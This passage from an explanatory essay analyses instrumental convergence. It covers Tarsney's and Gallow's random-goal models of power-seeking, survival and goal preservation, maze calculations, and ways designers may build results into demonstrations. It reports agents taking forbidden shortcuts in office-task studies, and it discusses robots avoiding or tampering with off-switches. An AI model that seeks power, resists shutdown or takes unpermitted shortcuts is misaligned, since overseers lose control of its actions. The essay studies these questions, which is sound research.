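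Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, in which case no means would be absolutely convergent. But Tarsney points out that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Random desires and survival

Gallow also starts from random goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow's agent has desires about every way the world might be, including those in which it is dead. In reply to a reader, Gallow pointed out that people can want to die, so an artificial agent could too. Gallow assumes that every world is equally desirable on average, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

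In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. If one action leads to survival and the other to death, every set of desires that favours survival has an equally probable counterpart that favours death, in which each value that was $x$ above the average is $x$ below it.

The tie disappears when the agent has choices to make later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose any one of nine later prizes. If all ten values come from the same distribution, today's prize is the best only one time in ten, so the agent waits the other nine. An agent with flipped desires could also wait for its own favourite, so flipping no longer cancels the effect.

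Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires for the same reason. An agent that keeps them can choose between $a$ and $b$ later, while one that adopts new desires will certainly choose $a$. With identical distributions, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation. Finally, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, provided the values follow a bell curve. An action that could lead to many worlds is worth an average of their values, which is seldom the highest value among the options.

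A bias towards having choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe or play Russian roulette, where surviving a round brings another choice. A maze version is easy to calculate. The robot can stay in its room for ever or cross a floor that gives way one time in six. There is no discounting, and the room, the pit and each room beyond the floor are worth independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With two rooms to choose from on the far side, crossing is worth on average

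$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.639.$$

Since the value of staying is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this is also the share of goals for which crossing is better. The share is exactly half with one room on the far side and 83 per cent with nine. Even if the pit is always worth 0, 56 per cent of these robots will risk it when the far side has two rooms.

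In the maze with the pit, Gallow's approach agrees with the proof that 12 permutations in 13 keep the robot out of it, because the robot enters the pit only if it ranks the pit above all twelve squares it could choose instead. The two approaches differ in what they assume about goals and about death.

The permutation theorems start from any set of rewards and rearrange them, without assuming that flipped goals are equally common. Suppose a robot can have room A for certain or an even chance of B and C. If one room is worth 1 and the others 0, the gamble is better in two permutations out of three. If two rooms are worth 1 and the other 0, the certain room is better in two out of three. Flipping turns each of these goals into one of the other kind. Gallow treats the two kinds as equally likely, and so gets even odds that the gamble is better.

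The theorems also usually represent destruction as a single state in which nothing more happens. In Gallow's model, the world continues after the agent dies and the agent may care what happens in it, so death can have as many outcomes as survival. The agent may also care about its own actions, a possibility that Gallow thinks many formal models leave out. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of $\pi$ might not want to stop calculating to take over the world.

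Gallow's independence assumption is hard to accept as a description of real goals. An agent that wants paperclips will like most worlds with many of them, and if its own work produces them, it will usually do better by staying alive. But this objection depends on knowing something about the agent's goals, and Gallow's main point is that ignorance of them isn't enough to support such a conclusion. A reader complained that none of the models included actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not a particular one.

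Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

### Did the designer put the result in?

People who see a robot fetch boots often complain that the designer built the result into the demonstration. If the robot follows a planning program, they are right, because the layout, the reward function and the discount factor determine the best plan before the program runs. How much this matters depends on whether the demonstration is meant to show that something is possible, explain how it works or estimate how often it happens.

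One example is enough to show that something is possible, even if someone built it for that purpose. The sponsor of the 2023 prize had a good reason to exclude purpose-built examples, but that was to test a safety method fairly. The robot that walks round the weak floor shows that a machine can avoid destruction without its makers giving it a wish to survive. It shows this only for agents like that robot, which had a complete map and knew the risk exactly.

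A builder varies one condition at a time to explain how a behaviour works. The builder of the worked maze chose the discount factor, but the risk of 0.344 above which the robot changes its route follows from the model, and anyone can check it. The explanation applies to a real system that has the same features: something to gain later, a danger that could prevent it, and an agent that can foresee the danger.

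The complaint is most serious for estimates of how often something happens, because the rate depends on which cases the builder included, just as the count of exits depended on the length of the corridor. In the office jobs, agents took the shortcut in 1.9 per cent of baseline runs and 17.6 per cent of runs where the official route didn't work. A test with equal numbers of each would have produced a rate of 9.8 per cent for the same agents. To estimate a rate for real offices from these figures, we would need to know how often real work leaves an agent with no permitted way forward.

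Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents are likely to do, so it needs evidence of this last kind. A maze can show that a particular agent pursues a particular means, and why. To show that a wide range of agents will do so, researchers have to sample the agents, goals and situations from those that matter.

A builder can also produce almost any behaviour by limiting what the agent can do. In Carlsmith's inequality, an agent with no good harmless option has a low $v$, so it may behave badly for lack of an alternative. The two Gemini models in the office jobs took far fewer shortcuts once they had an approved way to record that a job was stuck. A builder can just as easily make an agent look safe by removing the harmful option, since a robot that can't reach its off-switch can't tamper with it.

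| Question about the demonstration | Encouraging answer | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour absent from the reward? | The reward function pays only for the final goal | The behaviour may be part of the final goal |
| Does it survive a change of goal? | It appears for most goals on a list fixed in advance | It may be instrumental, but nobody has shown that it is convergent |
| Does it vanish when useless? | The agent leaves boots that add no speed | The agent may value the boots themselves or be following a habit |
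| Was it learned? | The agent discovered it without hints or bonuses | The result shows what is worth doing, not what an agent would discover |
| Does it hold in a new layout? | It appears in mazes the agent has never seen | The agent may have memorised a route |
| What was the agent unable to do? | It had both harmless and harmful ways to reach its goal | The missing options may explain the behaviour |
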